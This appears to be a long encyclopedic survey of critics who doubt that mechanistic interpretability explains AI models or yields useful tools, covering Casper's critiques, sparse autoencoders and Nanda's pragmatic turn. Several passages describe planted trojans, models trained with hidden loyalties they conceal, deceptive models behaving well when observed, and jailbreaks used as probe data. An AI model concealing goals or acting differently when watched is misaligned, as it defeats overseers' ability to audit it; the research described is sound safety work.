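# Critics who doubt that mechanistic interpretability explains AI or yields useful tools

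## What mechanistic interpretability tries to do, and the early warnings

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal components and causal steps that produce it. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Anyone with the file can look at every number and still have no idea why the network answers as it does. The field's name comes from Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to 2020, when Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to a network's decision.

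Critics of mechanistic interpretability argue that it has produced few tools that beat simpler methods, and that nobody can explain systems as complex as AI models by working up from their parts.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input (in a language model, for each token, which is a word or piece of a word). To compute this number, the neuron multiplies the previous layer's activations by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. A layer's activations form a list, which one can picture as a point in space, or as a point on a sheet of paper if the layer has only two neurons.

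A feature is a property of the input, or a concept, that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that weights connect features into circuits that each carry out one identifiable task. One of its examples is a neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detects cars. The weights show that earlier neurons excite it when they detect windows at the top of its field of view or wheels at the bottom. This claim is testable because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

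Probes and steering need only the direction that represents a property. Suppose a layer has just two neurons, and pictures of cars push its activations in the direction (0.31, 0.95). A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Here it would multiply the first activation by 0.31 and the second by 0.95, add the results, and report a car when the sum is high. Steering changes behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction. Adding (0.31, 0.95) to the activations for an empty street makes the later layers process the street as if it had a car in it. A researcher can do both without knowing how the network uses wheels and windows to detect a car.

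### From mixed-up neurons to sparse autoencoders

Many neurons stand for more than one feature, which makes a network harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that these share. They call such neurons polysemantic. The difficulty grows quickly when these neurons connect to each other, since two connected neurons with five meanings each give 25 connections to untangle.

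The car circuit hinted at the cause. One layer has a neuron that detects only cars, but in the next layer the network spreads "car" across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

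The two-neuron layer shows why it matters that concepts rarely appear together. It can represent five concepts as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, in the order cat, car, song, rain, bread, if activations can be negative. Cat lies along the first neuron's axis, so that neuron is fully active for cats and partly active (0.31) for cars and bread, which makes it polysemantic. When only a car is present, the car probe reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only the car. But when a car and bread appear together, their own readings fall to 0.19 while cat reads 0.62, so the same filter removes both and leaves only cat, even though no cat is present.

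Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and in 2026 researchers again disputed whether single neurons are as hard to interpret as this history assumes. But if superposition is what makes them hard to interpret, the sensible response is to undo it.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first tried training networks without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A small example shows why. A network has one on/off neuron and must handle four equally common features, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces this error, so it favors the polysemantic neuron.

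So they unpicked the activations after training, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + …

Each **d** is a direction, each f measures how active that feature is, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding **x** badly and for using large or numerous f values, so most f values end up at zero. In the two-neuron layer, a successful SAE would turn two numbers into five, one per concept. Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which mixed academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail, most of which they judged interpretable. They also admitted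 that they had no satisfactory metric for whether an SAE was working.

### The case for the programme

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the field's boldest goal, a "true 'MRI for AI'" that would have a high probability of revealing a model's tendencies to lie, seek power or give way to users who try to trick it. Developers would scan a model, use further training to correct any problems, and scan it again. There is a good argument for needing such a scan. Training might produce a deceptive model, and developers could not rule this out by watching its behaviour, because a deceptive model would behave well while under observation.

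Amodei cited several recent results as evidence. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. By amplifying one of them, they produced a version that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. They had also traced a circuit that names the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Amodei bet "strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and set Anthropic a goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

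Amodei also concedes in the essay that even a small model may hold a billion concepts, and that there is a gap between abstract theory and practical value. The essay's evidence of practical value is thin. One team planted a flaw in a model, several other teams found it, and some of those teams used interpretability tools productively. This falls well short of showing that they needed the tools to find the flaw.

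*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, gives a more sober account of the field's aims. It divides reverse-engineering into decomposing a network, describing what the components do, and checking the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this work is necessary because networks do not solve problems as people do. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, instead of carrying as a person would.

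The same survey shows how far researchers were from ambitious reverse-engineering, a near-complete account of how a network computes its outputs. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction had left out information that GPT-4 was using. As late as November 2026, the guiding question of another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), was whether understanding how models work makes them any safer.

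### Useful or true

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals. This definition allows two different standards. Olah and colleagues had already complained in 2020 that people judged interpretability methods more often by whether they were useful than by whether they led to true statements.

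A method can pass one test and fail the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to these techniques, describes how Anthropic built a probe to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos Preview registered a situation as an evaluation. That estimate is useful if a model might behave better when it is being evaluated, but the guide points out that such a probe teaches us very little about how the model works. By contrast, researchers have a detailed account of the modular-addition network's algorithm, but the account solves no known safety problem.

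Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain and makes predictions that could fail. They do not require it to be useful. So a critic who shows that a plain probe beats an SAE at some task weakens the case for SAEs as tools, but provides little evidence about whether networks have parts that people can understand.

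### Three early warnings

Well before critics combined these doubts into a case against the field, several experiments had shown that convincing explanations can easily mislead. Stephen Casper later drew on them to argue that interpretability had produced little of value to engineers.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially. Maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps did change. Integrated Gradients and a related method gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the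 network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values had lost its relation to the original. An edge detector, which uses no information from any network, produced rather similar images.

The sanity checks tested saliency maps, not circuits, and Olah wanted to get away from saliency maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also softened the verdict on particular methods. It showed that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided BackProp passes on images built to control for this. The principle that an explanation of a model must depend on that model still holds.

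The next result concerned feature visualisation, a tool that Olah's own group relied on. It generates a synthetic image that excites a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much these images help people. Participants saw reference images for one detector in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With synthetic references they were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the images did carry information. With ordinary photographs that also excite the detector, a baseline that needs no special technique, they were right 92% of the time, and faster. Experts did no better than lay people. The experiments were small (10 people, then 23), though the second replicated the first.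 The natural references may also have had an advantage, because the images to be judged were photographs too.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined whether such examples reveal what a neuron means. They fed sentences to BERT, a Google language model, and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and opened with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

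The problem was not limited to neuron 221. The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were randomly chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the randomly chosen sets, so the patterns were real. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Part of the reason is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences resemble each other, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction look coherent. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that track a word's frequency across datasets, but they object that researchers using one dataset cannot distinguish these from directions whose patterns are specific to that dataset. Their objection is far more about whether an explanation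 is true than whether it is useful.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The most general version of the worry appears in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), by Méloux and colleagues. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis. The paper collects similar results from AI, where probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal methods have all yielded plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues also ran 300 film-review sentences through a randomised BERT. Some of its activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe scored above chance.

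A standard correction for running many tests at once removes the correlations in that demonstration. For harder cases, the paper proposes running the same method on randomised copies of the network and accepting the finding only if the trained network clearly outperforms them. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Other comparisons use partly trained networks or shuffled labels, and each rules out a different alternative explanation.

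A finding can pass all of those tests and still not be the only explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model for answering questions about the network, such as how the output changes if a researcher switches off a given neuron. They score each explanation by its average error over those questions. If several incompatible explanations tie for the best score, researchers cannot use the evidence to choose between them, and Méloux and colleagues argue that this is true of most common interpretability tasks. Networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so a researcher can remove one, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it did nothing. The remedy is to test explanations on more searching questions or, failing that, to report all the explanations that tie.

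This position paper rests mostly on other people's experiments and does not show that any particular circuit in a trained network is false. Researchers have tested some circuits much more strictly. Olah and colleagues rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors by setting every weight by hand according to their theory, and the copies behaved much like the originals. Judging interpretability only by its usefulness does not avoid the paper's criticism, because a benchmark score that nobody has compared with a randomised network's could also be spurious.

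## Stephen Casper's test of engineering usefulness, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts, and he added two more in 2024. He argued that interpretability researchers had published thousands of papers but given engineers very few tools for real problems. He thought that if this research was going to help people control highly capable AI systems, it should already be helping more with existing ones.

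Casper insists on judging all methods by the same standard, with no extra credit for a method that is difficult or interesting. He illustrates this with a parable about two researchers trying to fix an image classifier with racial biases. If someone can find the bias by looking through test images, a study of neurons that finds the same bias has added nothing.

### What counts as evidence

Casper judges an interpretation by how useful it is, and he does not accept intuition as a test of usefulness. If a researcher generates an image that excites one neuron and the image looks like a dog, "dog neuron" is still only a hypothesis. Showing that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs is better evidence, but Casper finds it too weak, because the neuron could be doing something more complicated that happens to correlate with dogs. He would be satisfied if deleting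 the neuron left the network unable to classify dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but as good as before at everything else.

Under Casper's test, a tool can be useful by helping people predict how a network will behave on new kinds of input, guiding edits to what the network does, or letting people replace the network with a simpler equivalent, such as a short program. In each case, Casper asks whether the tool works better than other methods. The 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, which Casper co-wrote, defines understanding in similar terms.

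To see how often researchers met this standard, he looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI. He judged that none of the four he found had connected its method to anything of practical value. The sample was tiny, and one paper was about decision trees, but searching by title kept him from selecting only the worst examples. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* cites Casper on the poor uptake of these tools, but argues that researchers should first agree on what an explanation is and which properties it needs.

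### Four charges against mechanistic interpretability

In the sixth post, Casper criticised mechanistic interpretability, and Olah's line of work in particular, for cherry-picking, relying on toy tasks, depending on human labour and lacking competitive applications.

Casper's examples of cherry-picking are a 2017 paper on feature visualisation by Olah and colleagues and their later *Zoom In*. The images on the 2017 paper's cover are easy to describe, but typical images from a deep layer of a similar network are much less clear. *Zoom In* presents a few striking circuits chosen from a vast number of candidates, without correcting for that number. Casper also asked why anyone should prefer synthetic images when Borowski and colleagues had found that ordinary photographs help people more. A commenter replied with the 2017 paper's answer, that a synthetic image can show which aspect of a scene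 excites a neuron when photographs leave this unclear. Casper accepted this as a reason to use both, but still wanted a test on a real task.

The toy tasks included curve detection, modular addition and "induction heads", components that find an earlier mention of the current word and copy what came after it. His most telling example is a study by Wang and colleagues (2022) of how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a certain kind of sentence. In one such sentence, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, and the right answer is Mary. They said that the model lists the names, drops any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives skates to someone. The rule would drop Bob and Charlie, who are each named twice,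 and output Alice. GPT-2 Small correctly answered Charlie, so their account explained its behaviour only on the kind of sentence they had chosen.

In all these tasks a person could easily guess the mechanism. But engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so Casper expects dangerous failures to have mechanisms that nobody can easily guess. He therefore considers generating hypotheses the hard part. Researchers have to think of a program before they can check whether it describes a network, and they had been doing this by hand, with great effort, on small problems. Casper compares the task to program synthesis and to translation between programming languages, which are both hard to automate. He concluded that automating hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. He also pointed out that people outside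 the safety community had already extracted decision trees from networks and distilled networks into programs. One commenter thought full automation was too strict a requirement, and would accept methods whose human effort grows far more slowly than the size of the network.

Casper criticised the lack of applications in another 2022 paper led by Nelson Elhage. The paper presented a network as more interpretable because people could more easily form hypotheses about its neurons, but nobody had tested whether the hypotheses were useful for anything. Casper suspected that many people would be thrilled if circuit researchers removed the neurons behind a bias, or found hundreds of ways to fool a classifier by pasting one picture into another. Researchers using other methods had already done both.

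Casper also warned about circuits that researchers find by pruning. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) "trained" networks only by deleting the weights that did not help with a task. Even 20 weights allow 2²⁰, or about a million, possible subnetworks. So when researchers prune a model down to a part that can do a task alone, they may have created a compressed network that does the task differently from the full model. Casper wondered whether this was true of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

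Casper thought that the studies of curve detection and modular addition left little room for plausible doubt, and he praised Wang and colleagues for testing what happened when they disabled their circuit. He also defended exploratory research, including toy models, as something engineers do all the time, but he objected that it took up most of the field's effort. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he said that powerful AI might arrive soon, that safety researchers had leaned too far towards basic science, and that practical tests give a clearer signal of progress.

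### Planted trojans

Casper had built a practical test himself, using trojans, which are hidden flaws planted in a network so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in an image classifier by training it further on data with some wrong labels. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network report a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which could make the network label a photograph as a cicada. Because the researchers knew every trigger, they could measure whether a tool helped people find it. Trojans also resemble the deceptive models that worry safety researchers, because ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger in either case.

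The team first tried 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger patch. Even with this advantage, most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector at locating the patch.

Nine other methods generate or assemble images that make the network give a chosen output, so they need no examples of the trigger. A thousand people, in groups of 100, tried to pick the triggers from lists of eight options. Each group saw images from one method or from all nine together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best result was 49%. No method reliably helped with the style triggers. Images of what activates internal neurons helped less than images of what activates the output neuron, which suggests that studying a few internal neurons is a poor way to learn about a network's overall behaviour.

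This is only indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability, because nobody in the experiment traced a circuit. Casper had also helped develop several of the top-scoring methods. The team conceded that it was unclear how much a tool's failure on the benchmark should count against it. But networks learn planted trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may well be harder to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same idea to language models. The researchers gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked. An AI agent then tried to uncover the behaviours with various sets of tools. It did best with tools that prompt the model in many ways and collect the replies, without examining its internals. Interpretability tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, but these gains did not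 carry over to models trained by another method.

### Two challenges for mechanists

Casper also set two puzzles that required researchers to explain a mechanism, because the trojan benchmark did not. He trained two small networks on secret rules and challenged researchers to recover the rules. He and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, offered $1,500 in charity donations as prizes. The networks were still toy models, but this time the researchers explaining them had not chosen the task.

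One network sorted MNIST images, small pictures of handwritten digits, into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, worked out that it compared each picture with one particular image of a 1. Of the 200 neurons in a late layer, 48 detected similarity to that image, 31 detected similarity to its negative and 121 did nothing. If either group of detectors fired strongly enough, the network put the picture in class 1, and otherwise in class 0. To test this explanation, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another picture, chosen so that the swap should not change the output if the explanation was right. The output stayed the same in 93% to 94% of cases.

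Casper had written the rule in terms of distance: pictures very near to or very far from the reference image get a 1, and those in between get a 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used a similarity score instead, but the two rules are nearly the same. If **x** stands for a picture's pixels, **c** for the reference image's, and every pixel of **c** is pure black or white (0 or 1), then

Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2Σx(c − ½)

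The left side is Casper's distance and the last sum is their score, so a middling distance always means a middling score. Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he had given out the reference image as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network.

The other network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. It labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 according to a formula combining powers, square roots and thresholds. Casper trained it on half the pairs, and it labelled 97% of the rest correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that it had not learned his formula. Instead, each number adds a fixed amount to two totals, and the network answers 1 when both totals are high enough. In a similar swapping test, the network still labelled 94% of pairs correctly, against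 98.6% normally. They argued that it had mostly memorised the pattern in compressed form and filled the gaps from nearby points, so nobody could read the formula from its weights.

They did not see this as a defeat, because they had wanted to understand the network and had largely done so. Casper agreed and declared the challenge solved, with a caveat. But in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper also warned that researchers who study hand-picked tasks may come to believe that networks run neat programs. If networks mostly interpolate between examples, there will often be no such program to find, and understanding a network may teach people little about its subject. One small network is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially when it could score 97% without learning the rule, and the MNIST network did learn a compact rule.

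Casper noticed that a second analysis of the transformer, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, described the same process rather differently. He thought the contrast would make an interesting case study.

Casper called for future challenges to avoid toy problems. A commenter objected that toy problems need few resources, let more people take part and help isolate one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can discard any solutions that fail on larger models.

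### Ten predictions about sparse autoencoders

On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. It appeared later that month and covered Claude 3 Sonnet.

| What the paper might include | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Changing behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
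| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE and beating standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities while the SAE is active | 20% | No |
| Using an SAE to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
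| Finding and fixing a flaw that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Making edits that nobody had picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

The paper achieved the three items that Casper thought likely and none of the other seven. He still said that it fell short of his expectations and gave it a score of −0.74, which is the three items achieved minus the 3.74 he had expected on average. The shortfall is small, because if the items were independent, his probabilities gave about a one-in-three chance that none of those seven would happen.

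His more serious complaint was that Anthropic had shown eye-catching examples without comparing SAEs with other ways of editing a model. He began to suspect "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look responsible more than it makes AI safe. He also pointed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that recent advances had solved AI's black box problem. Commenters replied that this was the firm's error, since Olah had said publicly that many challenges remained. Casper thought this was basically fair, but believed confident headlines from Anthropic had contributed to the misconception. Another commenter argued that just learning that SAEs work on a large model was valuable, and that independent researchers could not have run the experiment.

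The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* gave researchers another year to reach that number, and it resolved "no" in June 2025. This is weak evidence, because three of the ten had already happened and the result would have been the same if four more had followed. The market's creator also presumed that the answer was no and waited briefly for objections.

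### Useful, and good for safety

In the fourteenth post, later in 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour. The lowest is "pontification", in which researchers treat a hypothesis as a finding. The second is basic science, in which they confirm a simple prediction. The third is demonstrating a useful kind of task on a toy or conveniently chosen problem. The fourth is useful engineering, which means doing a job better than other methods or doing one they cannot do. The fifth is a net safety benefit.

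Casper placed most of the best recent work among the demonstrations. He most admired a paper by Marks and colleagues (2024), who used SAEs to remove a known gender bias from a small model without labelled data that separated gender from what the model was meant to learn. This was a toy problem, but people looking for real flaws may not know in advance what they are looking for either, and he thought this kind of work could move the field in a good direction.

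Casper thought only one study had produced useful engineering, and only barely. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and taught them to skilled players, who improved. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, suggested to Casper that a new fine-tuning method also qualified because interpretability findings had inspired it. Casper was not convinced, because the method owed more to a general idea than to a specific discovery about a mechanism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts takes a broader view of what counts as useful engineering and credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better designs for language models.

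Nothing had reached the top tier, because a tool that helps engineers can also help companies build more powerful AI. Casper expected interpretability to be good for safety on the whole, since it should be easier to remove a capability with these methods than to add one. But he had little confidence that the leading companies would use them only for good, and he doubted that outsiders could check whether they did. He wrote that without a net safety benefit, the field would have been "at best, a big waste from a safety standpoint".

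Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, had gone further in a 2023 essay that argued against almost every theory of how interpretability would reduce AI risk. His central claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He also argued that detecting deception was out of reach, that successful research could speed up dangerous development, and that many risks would remain even if researchers solved interpretability completely. In a later review, he wrote that SAEs had worked better than he expected, that "out of reach" was a little too strong, and that he had probably been wrong about speeding up development. He kept his central claim for the time being because he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat classical methods on a realistic task. He also doubted that a list of a model's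 features could prove it safe. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger, and the SAE's training data never includes that trigger, the SAE may contain no feature for the misbehaviour.

Casper was more hopeful about the near future. He gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show researchers fixing a harmful behaviour at least as well as they could with standard methods. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile test, because the result would depend on what a team published first. Nanda had set up a prediction market on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. The market stood at 63%, which Casper thought was too low.

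## Neel Nanda's move from reverse-engineering to practical tasks, 2024 to 2026

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It then compared SAEs with a simple baseline on a practical task, the kind of test Casper had been asking for, and the SAEs did worse. In March 2025 the team made SAE research a lower priority, and by December it had dropped near-complete reverse-engineering as its goal.

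### Spotting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use the activations of a chat model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, to detect whether the user wanted something harmful. They took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words a text contained. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making alarming prompts harmless.

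The team expected probes built on SAE features to do better than ordinary probes on the new prompts. An ordinary probe uses every number in a layer's activations, so it can learn accidental differences between the training datasets. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less able to do this, provided the features stand for real concepts such as danger or violence.

Instead, the ordinary probe generalized better, scoring 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the new ones. This score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A single SAE feature could not separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on fresh prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed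 only about half the gap.

The SAEs had also lost relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new ones.

It is unclear why the SAEs did worse. They may have missed the relevant concepts, or they may have learned features for the accidental patterns too. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether a perfect SAE should win at this task. The result is evidence against SAEs as tools, but it is little evidence about whether the model contains concepts that people could understand.

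The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Otherwise the ordinary probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on new prompts. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Nanda also warned that the probe's near-perfect score sounds more impressive than it is, because hardly anyone had yet tried to fool such probes.

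### Other comparisons

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. The SAE probes did not consistently do better, even in conditions that might favour them, such as scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers could also find flaws in datasets without using SAEs, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that SAEs kept looking promising, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Nanda co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of his team's result.

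Other groups also got poor results from SAEs. Smith and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' benchmark AxBench, on which SAEs did poorly at steering models, and work by Farrell and colleagues, in which they did poorly at making models forget things. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

A few results favored sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found SAEs slightly better at detecting dangerous biology requests, because the SAEs could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues replied that a probe that learns which parts of the prompt to use does about as well. Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better at detecting personal information, except when all the text was in English.

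Nanda's team still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for. Researchers using SAEs to study invented answers unexpectedly found features that show whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers when it should have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Nanda was also impressed by the contest Amodei cited, in which teams searched for a hidden goal planted in a model. A team with an SAE won, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. But the contestants could search the model's training data, which included obviously suspicious documents. Nanda's team later conceded that some solutions were essentially elaborate text searches.

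### Why better reconstructions told them so little

In early 2024 the team judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but Nanda felt he learned little from them. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but it looked out of reach, and nobody knew what they could do with a smaller error.

Suppose a layer's activations have a total variance of 100, of which harmful intent accounts for 1. An SAE that loses only harmful intent explains 99% of the variance. Another SAE that keeps harmful intent but loses 10 units of other variance explains only 90%, yet is better for detecting harmful requests.

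*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar mismatch in artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. This is more serious than losing to a probe, because it suggests that an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still be wrong about what a network represents.

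### What Nanda gave up

Nanda had entered the field with much higher hopes. Olah's work on image models inspired him, and he later worked under Olah at Anthropic. He found the modular-addition network's algorithm by studying its weights. He told 80,000 Hours that he had thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a model, though he saw a good chance that they would fall short. By 2025 he expected a high chance of a medium payoff instead of a low chance of an enormous one.

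Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which lists several obstacles to near-complete reverse-engineering. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component was doing. Newer models also reason at length and use tools, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network.

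The team suggests that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. In the car detector, the legible part would be wheels and windows, and the tail would be the many small, peculiar cues that each make the network slightly more accurate. The team offers this as an interpretation of the field's record, since researchers have had success with the prominent structure and made little progress on the rest. That record would look the same if the tail were legible and researchers lacked the right method. The team's case does not depend on this interpretation, and the team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time and money.

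Nanda therefore gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as his team's goal, along with the hope that interpretability could guarantee that a model is not deceptive, though he doubts that any other method could either. The post denies that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. It calls this work one bet among several, and argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave around the same time, Nanda (2025) said more bluntly that the ambitious work had been basically useless for a problem Anthropic had faced with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a very simple technique had worked.

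### Starting from a safety goal

Under the new approach, researchers start with a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, turn out well. For example, they might want to stop future models from behaving differently during tests. They can't experiment on future models, so they look for a proxy task, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model. Success at a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

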